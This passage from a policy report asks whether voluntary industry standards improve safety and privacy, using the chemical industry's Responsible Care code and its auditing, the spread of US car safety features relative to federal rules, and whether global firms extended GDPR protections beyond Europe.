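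### What investors made of it

Once the code existed, an accident at one chemical company all but stopped hurting the share prices of the others. Barnett and King based this finding on 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 and the share prices of 735 firms. In their sample, an average accident still lowered the share price of the firm responsible by about 1.4 percent, and a worker's death lowered it by a further 2.6 percent.

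Fewer accidents cannot explain the change, because Barnett and King measured the loss from each accident. They also checked whether people had begun to forget Bhopal, but the time since the disaster explained little of the change.

Members reached out to their neighbours, as Barnett and King's explanation requires. They gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising. After touring an Exxon plant, one city manager said he no longer had his old fears about it, though he did not expect the industry to be safe all the time. Members seem to have carried out this part of the code, which was the part outsiders could see. The evidence is indirect, however, because Barnett and King did not measure whether members talked to their neighbours more than non-members did.

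### Bringing in auditors

In 2002 Terry Yosie, who ran Responsible Care, told the Duke Chronicle that the association was taking the criticism seriously and had changed the programme significantly that year (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). A management system had replaced the old codes, and a new security programme required verification by outsiders. His point was fair, because the study behind the criticism used data that ended in 1996. The changes also turned the programme into a good test of whether third-party certification can make a weak code effective.

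The association had another reason to change. Government rules covered 13 percent of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75 percent by 2002, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). By then, a company that followed the whole code was doing little more than the law required, and some companies had begun to distance themselves from the code.

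Certification became mandatory in 2005, and every member had to complete it by the end of 2007. Accredited auditors visit a company's headquarters and some of its plants, and the company must renew its certificate every three years. Companies can choose between the association's own management system and a version that also satisfies ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Members must also publish environmental figures. The association added new codes on process safety and product safety in 2012, and by mid-2013 its members had been through two rounds of certification. Barnett and King mention reports that new leaders disciplined some members for lax behaviour.

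Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, tested the effect on emissions with data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change at non-members' plants from the change at members' plants:

*effect = (members after − members before) − (non-members after − non-members before)*

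If a recession or a new law affects both groups equally, the subtraction removes its effect. The study found no statistically discernible effect on average, and the result held under several sets of assumptions.

In their 2013 draft, which used a slightly different set of plants, the result depended on whether changes in emissions were measured in pounds or as proportions. Members' plants released about 96,000 pounds a year more than non-members' plants before certification and about 38,000 pounds more afterwards. That change was highly significant, and someone could easily have reported it as a success. But a few very large polluters can dominate an average in pounds. When the researchers compared proportional changes, which count each plant about equally, members showed no advantage because emissions had fallen by about half in both groups.

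The draft did find some relative improvement among members in 2009 and 2010. Auditing may take a few years to work, but those were also the years around a deep recession, which could have affected the two groups' output differently.

*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) applied the same method to accidents at 1,136 plants and again found no significant effect. This is only weak evidence against an effect, because serious accidents are rare. In the paper's 2014 draft, which had a larger sample, members' plants had only 23 in the six years after certification began. If the auditors had prevented one accident in five, there would otherwise have been about 29, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of six.

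In the same draft, accidents fell after government inspections and fines. The inspections and fines may not have caused all of this drop, because an accident can prompt an inspection, and few plants have two serious accidents close together. Even so, the contrast fits the earlier point about INPO, since a government inspector can impose a fine, while an auditor can at most withhold a certificate.

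The auditors confirmed that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but they did not hold its plants to a fixed level of emissions. In the electric blanket example, the auditor raised *p*, the chance of exposure, and *F*, the loss from exposure, was $10 million in contracts for the smaller firm. If *F* is close to zero, more audits can't raise the expected loss, *p* × *F*, by much.

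Certification has a better but inconsistent record elsewhere. Vidovic and colleagues describe two careful studies in which plants certified under ISO 14001 reduced their pollution more than uncertified plants did. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a study of paper mills in Quebec with contrary results. Plants usually seek ISO certification voluntarily, and a company that volunteers for an audit probably expects to pass. Responsible Care imposed audits on firms that had mostly joined long before the audits were announced, so it is a better test of how auditing affects companies that did not ask for it.

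### What the comparisons leave open

Three groups of researchers, using different methods and together covering 1987 to 2010, found no convincing evidence that membership or certification reduced pollution. Their studies were not independent, however. Andrew King gave his membership list to the researchers who later studied certification, and all three groups relied on figures that the plants reported about themselves. King and Lenox note that members may simply have reported their emissions more carefully. If signing the code led them to do so, their recorded pollution would rise even if their real pollution did not, which could account for part of the 15.9 percent.

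A larger gap is that all these studies compare members with non-members, so they could miss the effect of a standard that spread to both. Suppose the code led to a cheaper way of treating waste, and firms outside the association copied it. Both groups would become cleaner, and the comparison would show no difference. A leader whose standard spread to every rival would look as ineffective as one whose standard changed no firm's behavior. The faster progress of non-members after 1990 is at least consistent with some spread. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger doubt that spread hides much of the code's effect, because members shared techniques with one another and should have gained more from them than outsiders did.

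The studies also cannot show which weakness did the most harm. The original code had no targets for results, no outside checks and no real penalties. Certification added only the outside checks. INPO had inspections and the backing of a regulator, but it also had fewer companies to manage and less competition among them. A chemical code that audited actual releases and expelled the worst performers would be a much fairer test of self-regulation, but none of these studies had one to examine.

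The association could help answer some of these questions by opening its records. Li and colleagues repeatedly phoned and emailed it to ask which companies had been members between 2002 and 2004. It refused to tell them, so they had to assume that any firm on the list in both 2001 and 2005 had stayed in the programme throughout.

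## Cars: whether buyers, insurers and ratings reward the safer firm

Car buyers ride in what they buy, while few people who buy chemicals live beside the plant that made them. If customers in any industry reward a careful firm enough to make its rivals copy it, car buyers should. Seat belts, airbags, electronic stability control and automatic emergency braking all became common in American cars. For the first three, figures that Kahane compiled for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, give the share of new cars that had them in each model year and so show how far each spread before the law required it.

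A carmaker may fit a safety feature because it expects a law to require it, or because leaving it out would look bad after an accident. The early spread of a feature therefore does not prove that buyers wanted it.

### Ford tries to sell safety

In 1949 the carmaker Nash put lap belts in 40,000 cars. When it checked a year later, people had used only 1,000 of the belts. The industry often cited this as evidence that belts would never sell, until Ford tried again with its 1956 models. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the US Department of Transportation, describes the attempt.

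Ford fitted every car with stronger door latches and a steering wheel with a recessed hub, and sold lap belts and dashboard padding as options. It set aside a third of its $21.8 million advertising budget for safety. Making belts standard seemed too risky because most buyers did not yet understand them, and putting five in each of 1.5 million cars, at about $5 a belt, would have cost $37.5 million.

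Demand surprised Ford. It asked buckle makers that usually supplied 50 a month for 1,000 a day. Ford said that 45 percent of buyers ordered the padding and one in seven ordered belts, while only 4 percent had ordered power steering in its first year. By a second count, 11.2 percent of Ford's 1956 cars had belts. Ronan thinks 5 to 7 percent of buyers across the industry took belts. That range includes Ford's customers, so the rate for all other makes was roughly 3 to 6 percent.

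Rivals responded quickly. General Motors (GM), which had half the market, had said it would not offer belts, but was offering them by late autumn 1955. But when Consumers Union, a product-testing organisation, tested 39 brands of belt early in 1956, it rejected 26, including belts that GM offered on Chevrolets and Pontiacs.

Ford dropped the safety theme within months, after Chevrolet pulled ahead in sales. According to The Henry Ford's museum note *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, many people in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell". Ronan disagrees, and the sales figures support him. Ford's market share rose slightly, from 27.6 percent in 1955 to 28.4 percent in 1956, while GM's stayed at 50.8 percent. Chevrolet also had new styling that year, while Ford's cars had hardly changed. The campaign probably did Ford no harm, but a gain of less than one percentage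 point would not have pushed GM to compete on safety.

GM may have had another reason to want the campaign stopped. Ronan repeats Ralph Nader's account that GM executives privately pressed Ford to end it because they thought advertisements about crashes put people off driving in general. If Nader was right, Ford came under pressure for promoting safety because GM, the largest firm, believed this damaged the whole industry's reputation.

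Ronan blames Ford's retreat for as many as 200,000 unnecessary deaths over the next ten years. That figure is far too high because it relies on Ford's estimate that belts in every vehicle would save 20,000 lives a year, which holds only if nearly everyone wears them. Kahane estimates that all vehicle safety technologies together saved about 4,800 lives in 1984, when every new car had belts but most people didn't wear them.

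### The belt Volvo gave away

A lap belt holds only the hips. Nils Bohlin, a Volvo engineer, designed a belt that also crosses the chest and fastens with one buckle, and Volvo began fitting it in 1959. According to Hagerty's *Three-point seatbelts patent was granted on this day in 1962*, it was the first practical three-point belt, though not the first ever made. Berg (2022), in *Sixty years of Volvo’s seatbelt patent*, dates the American patent to 10 July 1962.

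Volvo Cars and Hagerty both report that the belt spread quickly because the patent was free, but neither article cites a source. The estimate that the belt has saved more than a million lives also comes from Volvo, which had made it by the time Bohlin died in 2002, according to AAA Northeast.

In the United States, at least, the quick part is wrong. Kahane gives these shares of new American cars with three-point belts in the front seats:

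| Model year | Share of new cars |
|---|---|
| 1965 | 0.3% |
| 1967 | 0.7% |
| 1968 | 14% |
| 1969 | 28% |
| 1973 | 26% |
| 1974 | 100% |

Eight years after Volvo introduced the three-point belt, and five years after the American patent, fewer than 1% of new cars had it. The share rose in 1968, when the first federal standard took effect. That standard required lap belts and, in most cars, shoulder belts, but it let carmakers fit the shoulder belt as a separate strap. Most of them did, and very few people fastened it. NHTSA then required a single three-point belt, or some automatic alternative, from September 1973, and the share rose from about a quarter of new cars to all of them in one model year.

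A free patent saves a rival only the licence fee. The rival still has to buy the belts, anchor them to the car's body and persuade customers to put up with them. Volvo's free patent may have helped legislators more than the market, because they could later require the belt without giving one company a royalty on every car.

Volvo's story may fit other countries better, though Berg notes that Britain also required front belts in new cars from 1968. American carmakers had lap belts in the front of all new cars by 1964 or 1965, before any federal rule. But Wisconsin had required them in 1961, and by 1964 about half the states had similar laws. Building different cars for different states would have been awkward, so this looks like a small version of the California effect.

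Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA* reports that NHTSA credits seat belts with saving more than 330,000 American lives between 1960 and 2012, over half the total for all the technologies Kahane studied. That figure for one country makes a worldwide total of a million lives saved believable.

### Airbags and the insurers

GM sold airbags as an option on some of its larger cars in the mid-1970s. Only about 10,000 buyers took them, far fewer than GM had prepared for, and it stopped offering them after the 1976 models. Buyers were unreceptive to safety equipment at the time. Many 1974 cars would not start until the people in front had buckled their belts, and the rule requiring this was so unpopular that it lasted little more than a year.

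Most carmakers regarded airbags as expensive and unproven. In 1977 the government ordered them to fit either airbags or belts that fasten themselves, starting with the 1982 models, but in 1981, under a new administration, NHTSA cancelled the order. State Farm and other insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had acted arbitrarily. In July 1984 NHTSA issued a new rule that phased in automatic protection for people in the front seats between September 1986 and September 1989.

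Insurers had been pushing carmakers for decades. Ronan notes that in 1951 Liberty Mutual and a seat belt manufacturer asked Cornell University to find out how people are injured in crashes. The research undermined the popular belief that it was safer to be thrown from the car. In 1954 an association of insurers called a meeting to agree on standards for belts, which the carmakers' association blocked.

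Insurers pay for injuries in every make of car and don't compete with carmakers, so they gain when the whole industry adopts a precaution. A carmaker gains mainly from being ahead of its rivals. This difference makes insurers unusually good at getting around the free-rider problem and helps explain why they paid for research and lawsuits that benefited everybody. The chemical industry had no close equivalent, and after Bhopal some of its insurers pulled back from covering it.

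The 1984 rule let carmakers choose between airbags and automatic belts, so the following years are a rare test of what they and their customers preferred. Kahane gives the shares of new American cars. The first column covers only the kind of automatic belt that crosses the chest without a lap portion:

| Model year | Two-point automatic belts | Driver airbag | Passenger airbag |
|---|---|---|---|
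| 1988 | 12% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 1990 | 40% | 26% | 1% |
| 1992 | 28% | 51% | 4% |
| 1993 | 27% | 63% | 12% |
| 1994 | 19% | 84% | 55% |
| 1995 | 6% | 99.5% | 89% |

At first carmakers mostly chose automatic belts. Then Chrysler made driver airbags standard on all the cars it built in America by the 1990 model year. Its chairman, Lee Iacocca, had opposed airbags for years but now advertised them. Other carmakers followed, and drivers turned out to dislike belts that moved by themselves. In December 1991, Congress required airbags in every new car by the 1998 model year. The 1992 models were already on sale when Congress acted, and half of them had a driver airbag.

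The market deserves credit for the spread of the driver's airbag, but the law had limited the choice. Before the rule, carmakers didn't have to fit either an airbag or an automatic seat belt, and hardly anyone bought an airbag. Once every car needed one or the other, customers and carmakers settled on the airbag, the better option, three years before the deadline.

Buyers wanted driver airbags but apparently did not insist on passenger airbags. To encourage airbags, NHTSA had exempted cars with a driver airbag from having to provide automatic protection for the front passenger, but only until the end of August 1993. The share of new cars with a passenger airbag rose from 12 percent in the last model year under the exemption to 55 percent in the next.

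NHTSA estimates that airbags reduce drivers' deaths in frontal crashes by about 29 percent.

### Stability control and the moose

Electronic stability control compares where the driver is steering with where the car is going. If the car begins to skid, it brakes individual wheels to bring the car back on course. Mercedes and the parts maker Bosch developed the system, and Mercedes first sold it on an expensive coupé in 1995.

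In October 1997 the new Mercedes A-Class, a small family car, rolled over in a Swedish motoring magazine's test that imitates swerving around a moose. Mercedes stopped deliveries, changed the suspension and made stability control standard on the A-Class. As a result, a luxury device reached a much cheaper market, probably years earlier than Mercedes had planned.

American carmakers were slower. Kahane reports that in 2003 only about 7 percent of new vehicles in the United States had stability control. Among 2007 models, over half of new light trucks, vans and sport utility vehicles (SUVs) had it, but only 20 percent of cars did. In April 2007 NHTSA issued its rule, which required stability control on 55 percent of 2009 models, rising to all 2012 models. The industry stayed ahead of that schedule, mostly because of its trucks and SUVs. Only 36 percent of cars had stability control in the 2009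 models, rising to 75 percent in the 2010 models.

SUVs may have gotten stability control first because their buyers had more to fear. They also tended to cost more, which left room in the price for the equipment. Most pickups and inexpensive cars got it last, when the law was about to require it.

Carmakers' voluntary installation of stability control gave NHTSA the evidence for the rule. For various car models, Kahane compared fatal crashes involving cars from the last three model years without stability control and the first three with it. To allow for differences in how many of these cars were on the road, he compared rollovers with a control group of fatal collisions that happened on dry roads and were another driver's fault, since stability control should have little effect on those.

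| Cars | Fatal rollovers | Control group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without stability control | 353 | 1,437 | 0.246 |
| With stability control | 98 | 986 | 0.099 |

The reduction is 1 − 0.099 / 0.246, or about 60 percent. The same method gives 74 percent for light trucks, vans and SUVs. Because the method compares each model with its own earlier version, the result does not depend much on whether careful people choose safer makes. That kind of self-selection made the chemical code hard to judge. Stability control also reduced other fatal single-vehicle crashes by 31 percent in cars and 45 percent in the larger vehicles.

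A carmaker's enthusiasm for a safety feature is a poorer guide to whether it works. GM asked NHTSA in 1990 to allow daytime running lights, had them on all its vehicles by 1997, and in 2001 asked the agency to require them on every carmaker's vehicles. About 25 to 30 percent of new vehicles had them from 1997 to 2005. NHTSA then found that the lights reduced daytime collisions between two vehicles by 0.1 percent, which was not statistically significant, and it denied GM's request in 2009. If NHTSA had simply followed the market leader, every carmaker would have had to pay for lights with no measurable benefit.

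### A pledge with a number in it

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes if the car is about to hit something ahead and the driver does not react. Honda sold an early version in Japan in 2003, and Volvo made a low-speed version standard on one of its SUVs in 2008. Ten carmakers agreed in September 2015 to make it standard in the United States, and ten more joined in March 2016, according to NHTSA. The agency brokered the pledge with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund.

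The twenty companies promised to fit automatic emergency brakes to at least 95 percent of their light vehicles by the production year that ended in August 2023. In the 2017 fleet, Audi had them on 73 percent of its vehicles, Ford on 2 percent and Porsche on none. Toyota reached 90 percent a year later, as NHTSA reported. By the end of 2020, ten companies had met the target, but five still had the brakes on fewer than half of their vehicles, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020).

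The slower automakers then caught up. Stellantis, which makes Jeeps and Chryslers, raised the share of its vehicles with autobrake from 43 percent in 2021 to over 95 percent in 2022, according to IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022). In the final year, GM rose from 73 to 98 percent and Porsche from 70 to 96 percent. All twenty automakers had met the target by the deadline, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023).

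The late jumps suggest that the deadline mattered. But much of the increase came earlier, and there was no group of similar carmakers outside the pledge to compare with. Customers and ratings might have produced most of the increase without the pledge.

Even so, the pledge did far better than the chemical industry's code, and their different designs are a plausible reason. Responsible Care let each member set its own targets, while the carmakers shared one target and one deadline, and IIHS published each company's percentage by name. Carmakers reported their own figures, as chemical plants do, but anyone can check whether a new car has automatic brakes.

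Carmakers still found a gap in the wording of a second target, for vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds by 2026. It covered a company's whole output, not its heavy vehicles separately. If large pickups and vans are 4 percent of what a company builds, it can leave automatic brakes off all of them and still reach 96 percent. In 2023 GM already met the combined target with automatic brakes on just 6 percent of its heavier vehicles. In December, IIHS announced in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that all the companies had met the target, but it named only Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis as having equipped all of their heavier vehicles.

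The pledge also required very little braking. A system qualified if it cut the car's speed by 10 miles per hour in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 miles per hour, or by 5 miles per hour in both. Most systems do more. MITRE (2025), a nonprofit that pools data from NHTSA and carmakers, matched vehicle records with police reports from 16 states and found that the systems reduced front-to-rear crashes by 49 percent and crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and others outside a vehicle by 9 percent.

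The federal rule of May 2024 requires much more. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains that a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles per hour and must detect pedestrians in the dark. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives a year. The carmakers' trade association called it disastrous and predicted that it would make cars more expensive and annoy drivers. In January 2025 the association asked a federal court to review the rule, and the case has been on hold since February 2025.

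On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* attributes the proposal to preliminary tests of 2025 models, in which the brakes had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary because the industry already had more than five years to comply. The 2029 deadline still applies because the change is not final.

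The car industry fitted the basic brakes without a law but has gone to court over the more demanding ones. Its complaint about the technology may be fair, given those test results. But a company's willingness to adopt the cheap version of a precaution is weak evidence that it will accept the version that prevents most of the deaths.

### What a crash test tells a buyer

A buyer can judge the seats and the acceleration on a test drive, but not the strength of the frame. Rear turn signals are a small example of what happens when buyers cannot see a benefit. American rules allow them to be red or amber. Amber signals are easier to tell from brake lights, and an NHTSA evaluation that Kahane describes found that they reduced rear impacts on turning vehicles by about 5 percent. Carmakers seem to treat the colour partly as a matter of style. Of the 33 models in the evaluation that changed colour,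 20 changed from red to amber and 13 from amber to red.

Crash-test ratings let buyers compare how well cars protect their occupants. A testing organization drives a new car into a barrier at a set speed with dummies in the seats. Instruments in the dummies record the forces on the head, chest and legs, and engineers measure how far the cabin has collapsed. The organization then converts these measurements into stars or a word such as "good" or "poor". NHTSA has published results since 1979. It ran its frontal test at 35 miles per hour when the law required a test at only 30, so a car could meet the legal standard and still score badly.

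Carmakers responded without any change in the law. By Kahane's count, the share of new cars with improvements connected with this test rose from zero in 1981 to about 24 percent in 1982, 65 percent in 1984 and 97 percent in 1986. A later NHTSA study of real head-on collisions found that a belted driver in a car with a good score was about 20 to 25 percent less likely to die than one in a car of the same weight with a poor score.

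Euro NCAP, a testing body backed by European governments and motoring clubs, began publishing star ratings in 1997. A Volvo earned four stars that July, after carmakers had complained that the test was too severe for any car ever to do so.

The clearest case of carmakers redesigning cars for a new test followed a crash test that IIHS introduced in 2012. Only the outer quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits the barrier, roughly as it would if the car clipped a tree or a pole. Of the first 11 cars tested, all mid-sized luxury models, only three were rated acceptable or better. By 2016, IIHS reported, 13 carmakers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three quarters of those then earned its top rating.

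Ratings can also change faster than laws. IIHS introduced a test for pedestrian braking in 2019 and later added one in the dark. From 2023, a car had to pass the dark test to win the institute's highest award. In 2024, IIHS replaced its test for braking behind other vehicles with one run at higher speeds that also uses a motorcycle and a lorry trailer as targets. The federal rule issued that year may not bind anyone until 2031. But a rating cannot force a company to act, and a buyer who cares only about price can ignore it.

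### Building for the test

A carmaker may improve its crash-test score and little else. In 2016 IIHS took seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating in the new driver-side crash test and ran the same test on the passenger's side. Only one would have earned the top rating there. Some carmakers had strengthened the driver's side and left the passenger's side weaker. IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017, which removed the advantage of strengthening only the driver's side, but for about five years a good rating had meant less protection for passengers than they would have assumed.

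Legal tests have the same weakness. Kahane describes how airbags of the early 1990s endangered infants, children and some other people who sat close to them. The frontal crash test that carmakers had to pass encouraged bags that inflated with great force. In March 1997 NHTSA relaxed parts of the test to allow gentler bags, and 80 percent of the next year's new cars had them. The speed of that change suggests that the obstacle had been the test rather than the engineering.

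In the 1960s engineers worried that the folding front seats of two-door cars would swing forward in a crash. Several large carmakers fitted seat-back locks before a federal standard required them in 1968. The standard required each lock to hold 20 times the weight of the seat back, but did not account for the weight of anyone sitting behind it. In the 1970s about 99 percent of adults in rear seats wore no belt. In actual crashes at 30 miles per hour or more with a heavy person in the back, 85 percent of the front seats broke loose. NHTSA compared injuries before and after the locks were introduced and found no measurable benefit.

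Carmakers met an emergency-braking pledge that tested low speeds, and their systems now struggle at high speeds. Yet MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness* found that the brakes prevented 46 percent of front-to-rear crashes in models from 2015 to 2017 and 52 percent in models from 2021 to 2023, well beyond what the pledge required. Carmakers including GM, Ford and Toyota supplied data for the study, but the crashes came from police reports, which engineers cannot design for as they can for a test. Building for the test is therefore mostly harmless when the test resembles real accidents and the testers keep changing it, and does the most damage when the test stays the same for years and nobody checks what happens on the road.

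### When the market moved first

| Precaution | First sold | Spread before a US law required it | US law | Measured effect | Did the market move first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-point belts | Volvo, 1959 | Under 1% of new cars in 1967, 26% in 1973 | Required in front from September 1973 | All belts: over 330,000 American lives, 1960 to 2012 | No |
| Airbags | GM, 1970s | 99.5% of 1995 cars had one for the driver | Automatic protection phased in from 1986; airbags required from the 1998 models | About 29% fewer driver deaths in frontal crashes | Only after the law had made carmakers choose between airbags and automatic belts |
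| Stability control | Mercedes, 1995 | In 2007, 20% of cars and over half of light trucks, vans and SUVs | Issued 2007, complete by the 2012 models | Fatal rollovers down 60% in cars, 74% in light trucks, vans and SUVs | Yes in SUVs and expensive cars, no in cheap ones |
| Emergency braking | Honda, 2003 | At least 95% of light vehicles from 20 carmakers by 2023 | Issued 2024, due 2029, with a proposed delay to 2031 | 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes | Yes for basic systems, with a pledge; no for demanding ones |

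The market worked best for precautions that required no effort from the driver. A seat belt is a small nuisance on every trip, and people can refuse to wear it. Stability control and emergency braking do nothing noticeable until they are needed, so carmakers could add them without annoying buyers or making them think about crashes each time they drove.

Endorsement from someone other than the carmaker also helped. In 1956, Ford had only its own advertisements and some university research to support its claims. Later, NHTSA covered stability control in its crash studies and buyers' guides, and IIHS and the magazine *Consumer Reports* rated emergency braking. Price mattered too. Each new device reached cheap cars last, so their drivers depended most on the law.

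These four cases probably make the market look better at rewarding safety than it is. People still write about them because they all saved lives and became standard or nearly so. Amber turn signals also prevent crashes, but after half a century carmakers still have not made them standard.

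## Data protection: whether global firms apply the strict standard everywhere

Data protection is a hard test of whether large firms apply a strict standard everywhere or only where the law requires it. A carmaker that redesigns a car for one country's rules may find it cheapest to sell that design everywhere, but a website can work out which country a visitor is in and apply that country's rules to that visitor alone.

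The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It covers any information that relates to an identifiable person, and a company needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent, to collect or use it. People can ask a company what it knows about them, correct mistakes, have the data deleted or take it to another service. Regulators can fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. The law binds companies based in the EU wherever their customers live, and foreign companies when they serve people in the EU, but it does not cover an American company's dealings with Americans.

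### One standard or two

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's power to set rules for global business without other countries' agreement. In Vogel's California effect, companies lobby other governments for stricter laws. In Bradford's account, a company may apply the EU's rules worldwide even if no other government changes its laws, though she thinks such lobbying often follows.

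*Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) lists five conditions for one market's rules to spread to others. The market must be too big for companies to give up. Its government must be able to enforce rules and must want stricter ones than other governments do. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily leave, such as consumers, who mostly stay where they are, rather than a bank's trading, which can move to another country. These four conditions let the EU control what foreign companies do in its own market. The standard spreads further only if companies also meet the fifth condition, non-divisibility, which means that they find it impossible or too expensive to run a different standard elsewhere.

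Sometimes a company cannot legally follow different rules in different countries. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, American approval became useless because the companies could not merge in one country and stay separate in another. In other cases, following different rules is possible but awkward. American farmers who want to grow one kind of genetically modified crop for Europe and another for home need separate fields, equipment and storage, so some grow only the kinds the EU has approved. Minimum wages are easy to vary by country, since a company gains little from paying the same minimum everywhere.

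Bradford counted privacy among the areas where firms find it hard to apply different standards in different markets. She wrote that Google had to adjust its operations worldwide because it had trouble isolating its European data. But she also warned that companies would have a reason to invent ways to separate their markets. *The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021) gave an additional, non-technical motive for applying the strict standard everywhere: some firms cannot risk letting customers elsewhere think they matter less than Europeans do.

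If firms apply the strict standard everywhere to avoid the cost of running two systems, small sites should do so more often than large ones. Suppose a website loses 50 cents a year on each user whose data it handles under the strict standard, and a separate system for Europeans costs $2 million a year. A site with 40 million users outside Europe would lose $20 million a year by applying the standard to them, so it would pay for the separate system. A site with 1 million such users would lose only $500,000, so it would apply the strict standard to everyone.

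### Microsoft and Facebook choose differently

Four days before the GDPR took effect, Microsoft (2018) announced that it would extend the law's core rights to all its consumer customers worldwide. More than 1,600 of its engineers had worked on GDPR projects. In September 2018, Microsoft pointed out that the law did not require this extension and reported that 2 million Americans had used its tools for exercising these rights. In November 2019, it also promised to honour California's new privacy rights throughout the United States.

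Microsoft said it acted on principle, because it regards privacy as a fundamental human right, but it also had a commercial interest. In its May announcement, it told other businesses that most of them would find it cheaper to keep their data in Microsoft's cloud, where Microsoft could help them comply. Once it had built a dashboard for Europeans, opening it to everyone else probably cost little, since customers have to visit it and make a request.

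Facebook's users outside the United States and Canada all had contracts with its Irish subsidiary, so the GDPR would have covered nearly 1.9 billion people, only 370 million of them in Europe. According to The Irish Times' *Facebook to put 1.5bn users out of reach*, Facebook confirmed in April 2018 that it would move the other 1.5 billion, in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America, to terms with its American company, so the GDPR would not cover them.

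Facebook replied that it applied the same privacy protections everywhere, and it did offer its new privacy settings worldwide. But the users it moved could no longer complain to Ireland's data protection regulator or sue in Irish courts. Facebook kept much of the standard's wording but reduced the expected penalty for ignoring it, which is *p* × *F* in the inequality at the start of this report.

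Microsoft's record is less consistent than its announcement suggests. That May, its subsidiary LinkedIn moved non-European users from Irish to American contracts, while saying that everyone kept the same protections. A company can offer people a right without letting a strict regulator enforce it, as Microsoft's businesses did.

A worldwide promise can still have some force without European regulators, because the US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its own privacy policy. In 2018, Facebook said it would use facial recognition only for people who had turned it on. Europeans did have to turn it on, but Facebook had turned it on automatically for many Americans. This discrepancy was part of the alleged misconduct behind Facebook's $5 billion settlement with the commission in 2019.

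### What the privacy policies promised

Google and Facebook rewrote their privacy policies for users everywhere in 2018, and many commentators took this as proof of the Brussels effect. *Cost-Based California Effects* (Frankenreiter, 2022) examines whether other companies did the same. It tracks the privacy policies of 693 websites, 357 of them based outside the EU, roughly every week from November 2017 to October 2019.

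The growth of the American policies overstates the law's effect on Americans, because much of the new text did not benefit them. The policies' average length grew by about 17 percent between April and July 2018, mostly in the two weeks around the law's start. Pinterest, for example, showed everyone the same policy, which said that users in Europe could see, correct or delete their data. Amazon rewrote its policy for European customers and left the American one alone. WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, did the same.

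Frankenreiter had people read the privacy policies of 246 sites and score them on nine of the GDPR's requirements. They scored the American sites' policies separately for European and American users.

| October 2018 | Average score (out of 9) | Sites that met most of the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| European sites, for Europeans | 6.13 | 73 of 96 |
| American sites, for Europeans | 2.98 | 52 of 150 |
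| American sites, for Americans | 1.23 | 10 of 150 |

Most American sites met few of the requirements for any users, European or American. Of those that made an effort to comply for Europeans, most had taken active steps to exclude Americans from the benefits. A company could in principle treat Americans better than its policy promises, but the privacy professionals Frankenreiter interviewed dismissed the idea.

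He then checked whether the 70 non-European sites that had strengthened their policies for at least some users gave Americans and Europeans the same rights. Contrary to the cost argument, larger sites were more likely to do so. In his model, a shopping site with 22 million visits a month has about a 24 percent chance of treating everyone alike, and one with 113 million visits has about a 40 percent chance. The share of a site's visitors who came from the EU made no clear difference, though a site that does most of its business in Europe should gain the least from a second system.

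Dating and adult sites were the most likely to extend the rights. In the model, such a site has an 81 percent chance of doing so, compared with 24 percent for a shopping site of the same size. The exact number is unreliable, because a sample of 70 sites across several industries cannot include many dating sites. But a plausible explanation for the difference is that people want to know a dating site will keep their secrets, so it has more to gain from a strong promise. In the inequality, *R*, the reward from customers, is unusually high for these sites.

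The reason large sites extended the rights is less clear. Frankenreiter suggests that people may worry more about powerful companies, or that those companies hoped to persuade American legislators that a new law was unnecessary. If the second guess is right, a leader's voluntary standard can help its rivals avoid legal requirements.

Four of the five largest online services adopted the GDPR's protections worldwide, at least on paper. Because these few firms have so many users, the standard spread much more widely among users than among firms, and a count of websites understates how many people it reached.

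### Rights are easy to confine, code less so

A company can give only Europeans the right to delete their data by adding a sentence to its policy, but changes to how a website works are harder to limit to one region. Many sites load code from outside companies that measure visits or place advertisements, each of which can learn something about the visitor. If a site removes one company's code because of the GDPR, it may be simplest to remove it for everyone.

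In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Christian Peukert and three colleagues found that websites reduced their use of outside services after the GDPR took effect, including in situations the law did not cover. Frankenreiter considers the paper perhaps the strongest evidence for the cost argument. The paper also found that Google, the largest of these services, lost less than its competitors and so gained market share. A strict privacy standard can therefore reduce tracking overall and leave more of what remains to one company.

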